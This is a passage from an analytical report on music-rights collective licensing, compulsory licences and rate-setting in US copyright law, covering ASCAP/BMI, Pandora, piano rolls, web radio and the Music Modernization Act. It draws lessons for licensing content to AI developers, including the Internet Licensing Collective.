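In 1941, both PROs agreed to consent decrees, court-approved settlements that bind them to rules of conduct. The court extensively amended ASCAP's decree in 1950, and both decrees have changed since then.

Songwriters keep the right to license their own songs, because a performing rights organisation (PRO) may take only non-exclusive rights from them. A television network that dislikes ASCAP's price can go to a song's owner instead. Noti-Victor and Tang describe this rule as part of both the ASCAP and BMI decrees, but the Supreme Court noted in 1979 that BMI's decree did not specify it. Both sides in that case agreed that direct licences were as easy to get from BMI's songwriters as from ASCAP's.

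ASCAP and BMI must license their whole repertoire to anyone who applies. The licence takes effect from the date of application, even if the two sides have not agreed a price. They must also offer equal terms to "similarly situated" users, meaning businesses of the same kind that use music in similar ways and with similar frequency, so ASCAP cannot give an established pop station a discount that it denies to a new one. The rule does not entitle a streaming service to the rate that radio stations pay.

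Stations that use little music can choose a per-programme licence, whose fee depends on the revenue of the programmes that contain the PRO's songs. If a talk station earns $1 million a year, including $100,000 from such programmes, it would pay $5,000 at an illustrative rate of 5%, instead of $22,000 for a blanket licence. ASCAP's decree requires this option to be a genuine economic choice, since stations would have little reason to choose a per-programme licence that cost as much as a blanket one.

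If ASCAP and a user cannot agree on a fee within 60 days, the user can ask a federal court in New York to set a reasonable one. ASCAP must prove that its proposed fee is reasonable. BMI's decree gained a similar procedure in 1994. Wu observes that the result is much like a compulsory licence, since the music is always available and a court can ultimately decide the price.

The courts seldom use this power. Noti-Victor and Tang found only 16 cases in which a court had set a rate, 12 for ASCAP and four for BMI. In just under 40% of the cases, the court chose a rate that matched or was close to the user's request, and in only two did it choose the PRO's. A PRO that opens with an extravagant demand will seem to lose badly even if the court's rate is generous, so these figures do not prove that judges set rates too low for songwriters. There may be few cases because the threat of a court-set rate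 leads both sides to settle, as Noti-Victor and Tang think, but some users may also be unable to afford a case.

Most commercial radio stations avoid that expense by negotiating through the Radio Music License Committee (RMLC). Its agreements with ASCAP and BMI expired at the end of 2021, and it did not reach new ones until 2025. In the meantime, stations kept playing the music at the old rates and later owed the difference, according to the Broadcast Law Blog. A start-up negotiating with a newspaper has no such right to use the newspaper's archive before they reach a deal.

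### Why the Supreme Court did not condemn the blanket licence

The decrees did not settle whether blanket licences were legal. CBS, then one of three national commercial television networks, had bought these licences from both PROs since the late 1940s. It eventually sued, arguing that songwriters who sell at a single price are fixing prices.

US antitrust law treats ordinary price-fixing among competitors as illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn it without examining its effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", asking whether they harm competition more than they help it. A trial judge dismissed CBS's case after eight weeks of evidence, but an appeals court held that blanket licences for television networks were illegal per se. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one in *BMI v. CBS* (1979).

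The majority accepted that the songwriters had literally fixed a price, but it saw the blanket licence as partly a different product from the songs in it. A buyer can immediately use millions of songs without negotiating or risking a lawsuit over any of them. No individual songwriter could sell that, and nobody can sell it without setting a price for the whole package. The PRO also finds buyers, monitors performances and sues those who don't pay, all of which would be too expensive for most songwriters to do alone.

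The Court also gave weight to CBS's ability to bypass the PROs. Songwriters had not agreed to refuse direct deals, and the trial judge had found no legal or practical obstacle to CBS making them. The Court concluded that CBS "had a real choice." It also considered that the consent decrees already restrained ASCAP, that the Justice Department opposed treating blanket licences as automatically illegal, and that Congress had used such licences in copyright law.

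The Court sent the case back for further proceedings, including any examination under the rule of reason that CBS was still entitled to, and warned that the blanket licence might not survive one. It also thought that a national network might need a blanket licence much less than a local station or nightclub did. A frontier developer is more like CBS than a nightclub in that respect, because it has the staff and money to negotiate directly with large rights holders. The Court's reasoning supports joint selling most strongly where buyers or sellers are too small to deal individually.

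### Pandora and the withdrawal of digital rights

Several large music publishers wanted to keep the benefits of collective licensing while escaping its rules for digital services, because they thought the court-set rates for those services were too low. From 2011, EMI and then Sony/ATV and Universal tried to withdraw only their digital rights from ASCAP. This would have let them bargain directly with internet radio services such as Pandora while ASCAP went on licensing their songs to bars and radio stations.

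The courts refused to let publishers withdraw only their digital rights. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote, who oversaw ASCAP's decree, held that ASCAP had to license its whole repertoire to Pandora, including the songs publishers had tried to withdraw from digital licensing. Judge Louis Stanton reached a similar result for BMI, ruling that a song withdrawn from digital licensing had left BMI's repertoire altogether. A publisher could still leave completely, but it would then have to license every bar and radio station itself, which made it costly to single out a new kind of service for higher prices.

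In 2014 Judge Cote set Pandora's rate for ASCAP's songs at 1.85% of revenue. Pandora had asked for 1.70%, and ASCAP had wanted a rate rising to 3%. According to Noti-Victor and Tang, Cote reasoned that much of Pandora's success came from its own technology, and that songwriters were not entitled to more merely because the company had done well. The following year Judge Stanton set the rate for BMI's songs at the 2.5% BMI had requested. Pandora had proposed 1.75%. For a service with revenue of $100 million, the gap between the two judges' rates comes to $650,000 a year, so a newcomer can be sure of getting a licence from the PROs but can't predict its price.

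Cote had ruled in 2010 on which revenue should count towards a fee. MobiTV supplied television and music channels to mobile phone companies, and ASCAP wanted to base its fee on those companies' overall revenue of more than $54 billion. Cote rejected this and excluded the value that MobiTV added by assembling and delivering the channels. A percentage fee for AI would raise the same question of which revenue to count at Google.

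### Performing rights organisations outside the decrees

The decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI. SESAC, which dates from the 1930s, was too small to concern the government in 1941, and Global Music Rights (GMR) did not open until 2013. Neither SESAC nor GMR has to license everyone or accept a court-set rate. In comments to the Copyright Office in August 2025, the Radio Music License Committee and the Motion Picture Association said that GMR had recruited songwriters such as Bruce Springsteen and Bruno Mars from ASCAP and BMI by promising them higher pay.

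A radio station that needs a licence from every performing rights organisation (PRO) cannot get a lower price from one by threatening to switch to another, so more PROs need not mean lower prices, as more sellers usually would. Songs often have several writers (Beyoncé's "Alien Superstar" credits 24), who may belong to different PROs, and a PRO that represents a tenth of a song can stop a station from playing it. Stations also cannot easily avoid a PRO's music, because they broadcast advertisements and ready-made programmes containing music they did not choose. The damages for playing a song without permission can reach $150,000.

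Economists call such licences complements, and separate sellers of complements can charge more in total than a monopolist would. Suppose that the number of bars buying music is

**Q = 100 − P**

where P is the total price of all the licences a bar needs. A single seller would earn most by charging 50, and 50 bars would buy. If four sellers each controlled a licence that every bar needed, each would end up charging 20. The total price would be 80, and only 20 bars would buy. Each seller ignores the sales that its own price costs the other three, so together they earn 1,600, compared with 2,500 for the single seller.

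The two newspapers with similar archives were in the opposite position, since a developer that had one archive hardly needed the other. A developer can usually leave a publisher's work out of its training data, but a radio station cannot easily avoid one PRO's songs. Splitting up a collective seller is therefore more likely to lower prices in AI training than in radio, unless developers come to need particular catalogues.

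Recent radio fees are consistent with the broadcasters' complaint. BMI's rate rose about 20%, from 1.78% of revenue to 2.14% for 2022, with a later rise to 2.20%. ASCAP's rate also rose, under a settlement that covers almost 10,000 stations and more than 20 million works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP secures ‘higher rates’ in settlement with US radio broadcasters*. Both PROs had cited GMR's higher fees in court to justify charging more, and ASCAP had also cited SESAC's. Stations thus paid more to ASCAP and BMI even after popular songwriters had left them for GMR. But the committee accepted these rates voluntarily, and its board members present voted unanimously for the new licences, according to RMLC (2025). In its comments to the Copyright Office, the committee calls the extra cost of dealing with more PROs substantial but gives no total.

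Investors also seem to value freedom from the decrees. A majority stake in GMR, which the decrees don't cover, reportedly sold for $3.3 billion in 2024. BMI sold for $1.7 billion, even though it and ASCAP together control some 85–90% of the works performed on radio and television. The comparison is rough because the deals may have covered different stakes and GMR represents unusually popular songwriters.

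Ordinary antitrust law has provided some protection. Radio stations sued SESAC, and the settlement led to an arbitration that set its rates. CommLawBlog's *RMLC and SESAC Strike New Music License Agreement* (2020) warned that stations that did not join the resulting agreement might pay significantly more. But this protection came decades after SESAC began, and stations had to pay for a lawsuit to get it.

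### The dispute over what songs are worth

In September 2024, three members of the House of Representatives asked the Copyright Office to look into the growing number of PROs. Its inquiry drew over 5,000 comments, more than 4,600 of them nearly identical submissions from ASCAP's songwriters. The Office's November 2025 letter to Congress summarises the comments and does not recommend changes to the decrees.

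Businesses that play music complained of higher fees, more paperwork and a greater risk of lawsuits. The committee that negotiates for television stations said the stations had needed a fourth licence to play the same songs that three had covered before. According to the Brewers Association, many of its members had stopped offering music because of the fees and the threat of lawsuits. Nobody checked how many venues had stopped, but one would expect this result when several sellers each charge for a licence that every venue needs.

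Songwriters and PROs replied that competition among PROs gives writers better service and a choice of who represents them. ASCAP attributed the higher total cost partly to its growing repertoire and partly to users now paying "true market value" for some rights. Many on this side also consider the decrees excessive regulation that reduces the value of songwriters' property. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *De-Regulating the Songwriting Business* objects that a handful of judges decide what songwriters earn, under rules that predate streaming and even commercial FM radio.

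Both sides accept that PROs outside the decrees can charge more. They disagree about whether the extra money reflects the value of the songs or the power to block a station from playing them. The broadcasters' argument is stronger where a station has no practical way to avoid a PRO's songs, because the fee it pays is then weak evidence of what a competitive market would charge. But songwriters also have reason to distrust the court-set rates. Judges have to estimate a competitive price for a product that has no competitive market, and Cote and Stanton arrived at quite different rates for Pandora. The Justice Department ended reviews of the decrees in 2016 and 2021 without changing either decree.

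Letting users see who owns each song would be a less contentious improvement. Many licensees want a central, authoritative database. In September 2025, GMR and SESAC agreed to add their information to Songview, the database that ASCAP and BMI had created. Better records would help a venue avoid songs it had not licensed, but the PROs' databases carry disclaimers about their accuracy, so a venue that relied on them could still face a lawsuit.

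### Rules that helped new music users

The duty to license did the most to keep the market open, because the other rules are of little use to a business that cannot get a licence. It stopped publishers that remained in ASCAP from withholding songs from Pandora. ROSS had no comparable protection when Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. The duty depends on the rate court, because a PRO could otherwise comply by offering a licence at an unaffordable price.

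Percentage fees also helped, by letting a new service start small and pay more as it grew. But they don't make newcomers equal to large companies. Noti-Victor and Tang point out that companies such as Apple and Amazon can lose money on content to attract customers to their other products, while a start-up that sells only music cannot.

Non-exclusive rights and equal terms stopped established broadcasters from buying an advantage from ASCAP or BMI that a similar newcomer could not get. It is hard to say how much difference each rule made, because ASCAP and BMI have operated under the decrees since before television became widespread. The closest comparison is with the higher fees charged outside the decrees.

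Collective licensing also made it harder for small users to go without a licence. Coats (2026) reports in *Four Radio Groups Face ASCAP Suits Over Unlicensed Music* that ASCAP sued four radio groups with 15 stations between them in June 2026, alleging that they had played its members' music for several years without paying. Jing warns that collective bodies could bring standardised claims like these against small AI developers.

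Even a service with licences from every PRO may not have all the rights it needs. The decrees cover public performances of songs but not recordings of them, so Pandora also had to pay royalties set by statute for the recordings.

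## Compulsory licences and direct deals in music

Congress wrote the first compulsory licence in US copyright law in 1909 because it feared that the Aeolian Company was about to control the music for player pianos. Aeolian made the pianos and the perforated paper rolls that operated them. In 1902 it signed contracts with many leading music publishers for the exclusive right to put their songs on rolls, though no court had yet held that such a right existed. Aeolian's contracts are the closest historical match to the worry that a large AI developer will secure exclusive rights to training data, and they went further than any developer is known to have gone.

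### Aeolian and the player piano

A federal court ruled in 1888 that a piano roll did not infringe the copyright in the song, so anyone could put a song on a roll for free. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) recounts that Aeolian's predecessor had paid a songwriter for a licence as early as 1882, and that Aeolian continued to pay despite the ruling. Its motive is unclear, but critics thought it wanted the law to require payment once it held the licences to most popular music.

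The contracts of 1902 fit that suspicion. Aeolian agreed to fund a test case in return for exclusive rights, and by 1906 it had spent $50,000 on lawyers. The publisher White-Smith sued the Apollo Company for selling rolls of two songs by Adam Geibel. *Encoding Music* (Con Díaz, 2020) describes how the lawyers tried to prove that a roll was a form of written music, like a page of notes. One witness who had said he could read rolls spent nearly 20 minutes deciphering the opening chords of one before realising he was holding it upside down.

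In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Aeolian's side. It held that a copy of a song had to be something a person could read, and that a piano roll was part of a machine. Justice Holmes agreed with the result but thought a device that reproduces a song's sounds ought to count as a copy, through a new law if necessary.

Aeolian came close to doing on purpose what Lemley and Noti-Victor fear AI developers might do. An AI developer that helped make licences obligatory would share the benefit with its large competitors, but Aeolian would have kept most of the benefit because its contracts were exclusive.

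### The two-cent licence

Composers began asking Congress for payment before the ruling. At hearings in June 1906, John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert, who later helped to found ASCAP, complained that manufacturers used their work without paying them. A lawyer for piano makers competing with Aeolian replied that his clients would accept a royalty if every manufacturer could use the music by paying it, but that they objected to a right Aeolian already owned.

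The fullest account of what followed is a study by the law professor Harry Henn in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). The House committee that drafted the law had seen some of the contracts. More than 80 publishers had signed over to Aeolian, for decades, the roll rights in everything they owned or might acquire. Aeolian had also prepared a second set of contracts in case Congress created the right instead of the courts. The company's side answered in a pamphlet that the contracts did not cover all popular songs and left out sound recordings. White-Smith's treasurer thought Aeolian's competitors had "greatly exaggerated" the danger, but his firm had sided with Aeolian in court.

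In the *1909 Copyright Act*, the U.S. Congress gave songwriters the right they wanted and removed the part that Aeolian could exploit. The owner of a song could keep it off rolls and records altogether. But once the owner had used it that way, or had permitted or knowingly tolerated such use, anyone else could make "similar use" of the song for two cents a copy. Aeolian's competitors could therefore issue their own rolls of a new song as soon as Aeolian issued one.

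The licence covered the song but not the work of turning it into a roll, so a newcomer still had to make its own rolls. In 1912 Aeolian sued the Royal Music Roll Company for copying its rolls, and the judge held that a manufacturer could not "pirate the work of a competitor", according to a trade report preserved by Mechanical Music Digest.

The price came out of bargaining between industries. After hearings in March 1908, songwriters, piano makers and record makers agreed on a uniform royalty, though the record makers thought two cents too much for cheap records. Bills introduced over the next year proposed other rates, including a tenth of the retail price, 5% of the manufacturer's receipts, and the lowest royalty the owner charged anyone. The bill that passed returned to two cents. Lawmakers regarded this as equivalent to 5% of the manufacturer's price, which implies a price of about 40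 cents, but the statute specified only the two cents.

### Competition and songwriters' pay

It is hard to measure how much the licence helped new companies, because rolls had been free of royalties before it. Several manufacturers already had very large catalogues, one with 16,500 selections. The licence probably did more to keep these companies in business than to bring in new ones. Without it, a right to control rolls would have cut them off from new songs from publishers under contract to Aeolian. Songs copyrighted before July 1909 stayed free for everyone.

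The licence did not stop Aeolian from seeking other advantages. About ten years later the Federal Trade Commission investigated it over claims that included price-fixing and issued a cease-and-desist order. But Aeolian could no longer use control of songs against its competitors. Several other countries copied the American rule. The Talking Machine World (1910), a trade journal, reported the same argument in a debate over an international rule on composers' rights: one large manufacturer might otherwise buy up enough music to shut out the rest.

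This openness reduced songwriters' income. The rate stayed at two cents from 1909 until 1978, while consumer prices rose roughly sevenfold. A song that sold a million copies earned at most $20,000 under the licence in both 1909 and 1977. Writers could accept less in a private deal, but no record company had reason to pay more than the law required. The most popular writers presumably lost the most, since they could have charged the highest prices.

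The loss looks smaller compared with the price of records. If a manufacturer sold a ten-song album for $4 in the 1970s, the songwriters received 20 cents, still 5% of the price. Music had become cheaper relative to other goods, and long-playing records carried more songs. The Engelberg Center at New York University also points out that nearly all the great American standards date from after 1908. So the low price did not end songwriting, though George Gershwin and Cole Porter also earned money from theatres, sheet music and ASCAP.

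In *Reconceptualizing Compulsory Copyright Licenses*, Victor (2020; Noti-Victor in the later papers) defends low rates, arguing that regulators often kept music royalties low on purpose so that new ways of spreading music could grow, from the player piano to digital radio. On this view, a compulsory licence saves the cost of negotiating but also moves money from creators to the companies that distribute their work, so setting the price is a political choice.

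### How web radio pays for recordings

A recording has a separate copyright from the song, and US law treats three kinds of users of recordings differently. AM and FM stations pay nothing for recordings. Web radio services, which choose the next song for the listener, may play any commercially released recording if they pay a statutory rate and limit how often they repeat an artist. On-demand services such as Spotify, where the listener chooses, have no statutory licence for recordings, so they must reach a deal with each record company.

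The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, sets the web radio rate for five years at a time. By law, it must find the price that "a willing buyer and a willing seller" would have agreed on. It must also consider whether a service promotes record sales or replaces them, as *Sparing Internet Radio* explains. SoundExchange collects the royalties.

The Board works like a court. In the case that set rates for 2016 to 2020, it heard 47 witnesses, 16 of them experts, and admitted more than 12,000 pages of documents. *Identifying an “Effectively Competitive” Market* (Strickler, 2025) is an inside account by the Board's economics judge. The Board had difficulty finding a market price for licences that the law had removed from the open market.

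SoundExchange's economist started from the deals that record companies strike with on-demand services. He assumed that royalties should bear the same relation to subscription prices in both markets:

**A / B = C / D**

where A is the price of an on-demand subscription, B is the royalty it pays, C is the price of a web radio subscription, and D is the royalty to be found. On-demand subscriptions cost about twice as much, so web radio should pay half the royalty, or $0.0025 each time a listener heard a recording in 2016.

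Pandora's economist proposed less than half of that for its free, advertising-funded service. He relied on a contract between Pandora and Merlin, an agency for thousands of independent record companies. Merlin had accepted a lower royalty in return for more plays, a practice called steering. Strickler gives a hypothetical example. At $0.0020 a play, 1,000 plays earn Merlin $2.00. If Merlin cuts its price to $0.0018 and Pandora plays its music 1,150 times, Merlin earns $2.07. Pandora pays less for each of those plays, and the other record companies lose 150 plays, so they have a reason to cut their prices too.

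The Board used both methods. For subscriptions it followed SoundExchange's approach but took off 12%, because the on-demand deals came from a market without real price competition. For free services it relied on Pandora's contract and a similar one between iHeart and Warner, since surveys showed that most listeners to free web radio would never pay for a subscription. The record companies objected that in reality they would forbid steering or threaten to withdraw their whole catalogues. The Board answered that such threats were a use of the market power the rate was supposed to exclude.

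Steering works on web radio because listeners do not request particular songs. A developer choosing among similar news archives is in much the same position as Pandora, so it may have less need for an official price than a service that must license from every seller.

### The 2007 rates and the small webcasters

A licence that no owner can refuse is still useless to a company that cannot pay for it. In March 2007 the Copyright Royalty Board set web radio rates for 2006 to 2010, starting at $0.0008 per song per listener and rising to $0.0019. The 2006 rate applied retroactively. Until then, many small webcasters had paid about a tenth of their revenue in royalties.

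A station with an average of 500 listeners, 15 songs an hour and revenue of $100,000 a year would owe for 65.7 million plays a year, or about $53,000 at the first rate and $125,000 at the last. Under the old terms it would have paid around $10,000. A fee per play can be hard on newcomers, even though it shrinks with the audience, because it takes no account of how little a young service may earn from each listener.

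Webcasters protested by going silent for a day in June 2007, and supporters in Congress introduced a bill to overturn the rates. Pandora's founder said in 2008 that the company might soon have to close. Congress passed laws in 2008 and 2009 that let SoundExchange negotiate substitute rates and apply them across the industry. Small webcasters could again pay a fee based mainly on revenue. Pandora and similar services got a lower rate per play but had to pay at least a quarter of their revenue.

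Under the settlement, services like Pandora paid $0.0013 a play in 2014, when the Board's standard rate was $0.0023. By law, the Board could not use the settlement as evidence in later cases. When the settlement expired at the end of 2015, small commercial webcasters lost the option of paying a share of revenue. Live365, which hosted thousands of small stations, closed the next month, though its investors had also pulled out. It reopened under a new owner in 2017.

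The episode supports compulsory licences less than it first appears to. Web radio survived because webcasters could bypass the Board and appeal to Congress, and Pandora had millions of listeners who could write to their representatives. A newer industry with fewer users might not have won Congress's help.

### Direct deals for on-demand streaming

An on-demand service cannot steer its listeners away from an expensive record company, because they ask for songs by name. It therefore needs the catalogues of Universal, Sony and Warner, so any one of them can prevent it from opening. At Columbia Law School's *Kernochan Symposium 2024* (2024), Strickler said the evidence before the Board showed that the major companies did not negotiate on price with these services. Their contracts contained most-favoured-customer clauses and bans on steering.

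Record companies have also demanded money in advance. A 2011 contract between Sony and Spotify, leaked to The Verge in 2015, required Spotify to pay up to $42.5 million in advances over three years. An advance counts towards the royalties a service later owes, so it costs a successful service little. A small service whose royalties fall short of the advance in effect pays a flat fee instead of a percentage. For example, if a service owes a record company 20% of its revenue, with a guaranteed minimum of $5 million a year, it pays $20 million on revenue of $100 million and the minimum has no effect. If its revenue is only $4 million, it still has to pay $5 million, which is more than it takes in.

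The major record companies also took shares in Spotify. Warner sold its stake for $504 million after Spotify listed on the stock market in 2018. Paying in shares can help a start-up that is short of cash. But a record company that owns part of one service has some reason to want that service to do better than others applying for a licence, and the record company also decides what those applicants must pay.

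Sellers with this much power can also preserve competition among their customers. When the Board set web radio rates for 2021 to 2025, the evidence showed that record companies had given Spotify a lower rate because they feared being left with only Apple, Amazon and Google as customers. One witness called the record companies' whole business "a rounding error" for those three. Publishers may have a similar interest in selling to more than a few AI developers. But Spotify already had the most subscribers of any independent service, and the record companies had no comparable reason to help a small one.

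### Which services survived

Under the statutory licence, a web radio service could notify the owners, pay the rate and play nearly everything from its first day, so hobbyists and small companies entered alongside Pandora and iHeart. Spotify opened in Europe in 2008 but did not reach the United States until 2011, after long negotiations with the record companies. A start-up with less money might not have survived them.

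Web radio has had more small entrants than on-demand streaming, but neither licensing regime has produced many large, profitable independent companies. Many small webcasters closed. Pandora rarely made a profit, and the satellite radio company Sirius XM bought it in 2019. Among on-demand services, Rdio went bankrupt in 2015. The largest that remain are Spotify, which had its first full year of profit in 2024, and services owned by Apple, Amazon and Google, companies that can afford to lose money on music.

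The two markets differ in more than their licences. Many people will pay for on-demand services, while in one survey before the Board 79% of respondents were unlikely to pay for a subscription to a streaming service. Web radio also competes with AM and FM stations, which pay nothing for recordings. As on-demand services improved, listeners who wanted to choose their own songs left web radio. Pandora made deals with the record companies and added an on-demand service in 2017. The comparison is good evidence that a statutory licence lets more companies start, but it doesn't reliably show how many would last.

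### The Music Modernization Act

Streaming services also need rights in the songs, and the 1909 compulsory licence still covered these. It worked poorly for a service with tens of millions of tracks. The old procedure required a record maker to send each song's owner a notice by registered mail, and as late as 2018 services were still clearing songs one at a time. They often could not find the owners, and songwriters sued over songs that services had played without a licence.

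The Music Modernization Act of 2018 replaced this with a blanket licence. A digital service applies once, reports what it plays and pays for the copying of every song at the Board's rate. A single body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, collects the money and looks for the owners. The Act also limited what existing services could owe in newer lawsuits over their past use of songs. Companies founded later did not need this protection because they had no past use to be sued over.

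Keeley (2025), in *Using Past Legislation as a Template for Future AI Licensing Legislation*, recounts how Congress chose this design. Keeley was the Act's lead negotiator and had worked on a failed 2006 bill that would have let several agents issue licences. By 2018 the industry preferred a single agent, largely because SoundExchange had worked well as the only distributor of web radio royalties. The Board sets the price, so a single collective cannot raise it. Having one collective also spares services the growing number of separate bills that radio stations complain of receiving from performing rights organisations.

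The services also pay the collective's running costs, an arrangement Keeley calls unprecedented in US copyright. This means the costs aren't deducted from songwriters' royalties, but the effect on newcomers depends on how the services divide the bill. If 30 services split $30 million equally, each pays $1 million, however small it is. If they split it by number of plays, a service with a thousandth of the plays pays $30,000.

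The Act did not regulate the price of recordings for on-demand services, which limits how much low song rates can help a newcomer. *The Seesaw Effect* (Lichtman 2024) examines how the unregulated deals for recordings interact with regulated song rates. Lichtman had testified for iHeart before the Board, but simple arithmetic shows the basic problem. Suppose a service charges $10 a month and needs $3 to cover its other costs, so it can pay $7 for music. If songs cost $1.50, the record companies can together demand up to $5.50. If the Board cuts the song rate to $1.00, they can demand $6.00, and the service is no better off. A compulsory licence helps a new company much less when the company also needs something from a seller who can set any price.

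### Delay, error and lobbying

Official prices can arrive very late. For the five-year song royalty period that began in 2018, the Copyright Royalty Board decided that services would pay a share of their revenue or a share of what they spent on content, whichever was higher. The judges disagreed, and an appeals court sent the case back. The revised decision appeared in August 2023, more than seven months after the period had ended. A service that opened in 2018 could get every song it wanted, but it could have closed before the final royalty rates were known.

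Separate authorities can also set very different prices for a recording and the song it contains. In the first three months of 2014, Pandora played Pharrell Williams's "Happy" more than 43 million times. It paid $56,000 for the recording and $2,700 for the song, according to *Toward an Efficient Licensing and Rate-Setting Regime* (2016). The Board's system governed the price of the recording, and the consent decrees governed the price of the song. Nobody knows the correct ratio, but it is hard to believe that a free market would have valued the recording at twenty times the song.

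A private deal can correct some of these errors, because a statutory licence still lets the two sides agree on other terms. Merlin's members and Pandora could each have fallen back on the official rate, so their contract had to leave both better off. Sellers who want more plays can undercut an official rate that is too high, as Merlin did, but they have no way to get more when the rate is too low. Songwriters were in that position for almost 70 years.

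They could only lobby for a higher rate, because the 1909 Act fixed it as a sum of money. Any increase needed a new law, which record companies had good reason to oppose. The head of the Copyright Office proposed abolishing the licence in 1961, but it had become popular enough to survive the next major revision of copyright law in 1976, which raised the rate to 2.75 cents and set up a tribunal to review it. Regular reviews prevent another seventy-year freeze, but the two sides now contest the rate every five years in what Abowd, in *Something Old, Something New*, calls a "convoluted quasi-trial". Abowd works for a music publisher, but the services have complained about the process too.

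Lobbying now extends to the rules the judges apply. The Music Modernization Act requires the Board to set song rates, like web radio rates, at what a willing buyer and seller would agree to. Before that, the Board could weigh public access to music and fair returns for both sides. Victor, who represented a participant in the 2018 case, argues that the change has raised rates and made it harder for new services to operate. Songwriters can reply that the two-cent rate was also a policy choice, and that it cost them income. Noti-Victor and Tang add that Congress designed most of copyright's tools for policing market entry before digital markets existed, and that these tools now work poorly against anticompetitive behaviour.

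Direct deals avoid official delay and most of the lobbying, but they let the seller decide who may enter the market. A compulsory licence removes that power and opens the price to public dispute. Any service, however small, can use the resulting rate, but the companies that can pay for economists and lobbyists have the most influence over how it is set.

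## Voluntary collective licences for AI

Rights holders can offer every AI developer the same licence without a new law by authorising one organisation to license their work together, as American songwriters did through ASCAP. Such a scheme can start quickly because it is voluntary for both owners and developers, but in the United States no court or royalty board automatically checks its prices.

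A collective licence for AI starts with a mandate, the permission copyright owners give to a licensing organisation. The organisation then decides which uses to license, sets a fee and divides the money among its members. Works whose owners never joined stay outside the licence unless the law extends it to them.

### How the Internet Licensing Collective works

The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) is a nonprofit led by publishers. It began in September 2025 as the RSL Collective, alongside a technical standard called Really Simple Licensing (RSL Standard, *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing*, 2025). It relaunched under its new name in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Its first licensee is Yahoo Scout, which uses AI to answer search queries, according to Schwartz's *The Internet Licensing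 Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (2026).

Publishers can join the RSL Collective for free. They can join one month and leave the next, and they can still make their own deals with developers (Veseling, 2026, *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*). The collective negotiates for its members, tracks how licensees use members' content, and bills and audits the licensees, according to RSL Collective's *Collective Representation for the Internet*. It keeps a percentage of the money to cover its costs and passes the rest on to members.

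A publisher's freedom to leave the collective suits retrieval better than training. If a publisher leaves in March, Scout can stop fetching its articles in April. A developer cannot easily remove those articles from a model it has already trained, so a training licence would need to outlast the publisher's membership.

Yahoo pays a blanket fee for access to the members' content. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, would not tell Guaglione how much, but said the fee depends on "demand-side revenue", presumably what Yahoo earns from Scout. Leeds presents this as a way to let newcomers in, since a company with little revenue would pay little under a percentage fee. The percentage is undisclosed, and a high minimum fee would undo much of the benefit.

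In earlier material, the RSL Collective promised royalties each time a work helped generate an AI output. A per-use charge could be much harder on a newcomer that earns little from each answer, as such charges were on small web radio stations after 2007.

Use still determines how the ILC divides the money. A publisher earns less when an AI product uses its article to check a fact than when the product displays the article's information and credits the publisher, as Guaglione explains. In simplified form:

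**payment = pot × (publisher's weighted uses / all weighted uses)**

where the pot is the licensee's fee minus the collective's costs, and a use has more weight if the product displays and credits the content. Suppose an AI search engine earns $10 million, pays 10% of it and leaves a pot of $900,000 after costs. It uses one publisher's articles to check 600,000 facts, with a weight of 1, and displays another's 100,000 times, with a weight of 3. The first publisher gets $600,000 and the second $300,000. If the search engine used both publishers' articles twice as often but earned no more, their payments would stay the same.

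The licence gives Yahoo no rights over work by anyone outside the collective, so Yahoo needs separate deals or a legal exception to use that work. John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, says millions of publishers own content that AI companies want. Most of them are therefore still outside the collective, although members such as Reddit host writing by a great many people.

Yahoo is also an unusual first customer. It backed the standard in 2025, and Veseling lists it among the publishers the collective represents, so it is both a buyer and a seller. Its licence shows that the collective can make a sale, but it is weak evidence that an independent developer would pay. Frontier developers may see less need for the licence because some of the largest members, including Reddit and People Inc., already sell to them directly.

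### Whether the ILC sells training rights

The only licence the ILC is known to have sold covers AI search answers. Its rules divide the money based on retrieval, grounding, display and credit, none of which measures how much training on an article improves a model.

The technical standard covers more than the collective licence. *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, RSL Collective's evidence to a House of Lords committee, explains that a website can set separate terms for training, AI summaries and ordinary search, and can vary them by country or between commercial and non-commercial users. A publisher could therefore stay visible in search while asking developers to pay for training. But publishing terms does not make anyone accept them, and a price in a machine-readable file is not a collective training licence.

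### The 15–35% projection

On the day of the relaunch, Mather Economics, a firm that analyses publishing, estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. It projected that these payments could exceed the US display advertising market within three years. Guaglione reports that Mather started from the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. It then applied its own economic model, which uses scaling laws, formulas that relate an AI model's performance to the amount of its training data.

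The estimate is a projection, and no developer has agreed to pay that price. A scaling law can help estimate how much worse a model would be with less data, but this gives only an upper limit on the price. A figure for training data in general would also overstate what one collective could charge, because the collective can withhold only its members' work.

A fee of 15% to 35% of revenue would cost Anthropic between $2.5 billion and $5.9 billion a quarter, based on its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Computing cost Anthropic about 48% of its revenue in the second quarter, so a 35% fee on top would have left 17% for everything else. The illustrative entrant with revenue of $50 million would owe between $7.5 million and $17.5 million a year, which is far below the $300 million of the flat-fee example but still a heavy charge for a company that probably has no profit yet.

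### Licences for training and for AI at work

Several older collecting societies have also begun to license works for use with AI. Some of their licences let a business use copyrighted material with AI internally, and others let a developer train a model on it.

| Organisation | Works | AI use covered |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright Clearance Center, United States | Published text | Internal use by businesses |
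| Copyright Agency, Australia | News | Prompts, and sharing the results with colleagues |
| VG WORT, Germany | Published text | Internal use by businesses |
| Copyright Licensing Agency, United Kingdom | Published text | Training, fine-tuning and retrieval |
| GEMA, Germany | Songs | Training and generated music |
| STIM, Sweden | Songs | Training and generated music |

The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), whose photocopying licences counted against Texaco, added AI rights to the annual licences it sells to businesses. Employees of a licensed company can, for example, use an AI tool to summarise a journal article. *Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026) describes the Australian licence as a similar extension of an existing business licence. ProMarket also lists VG WORT's licence.

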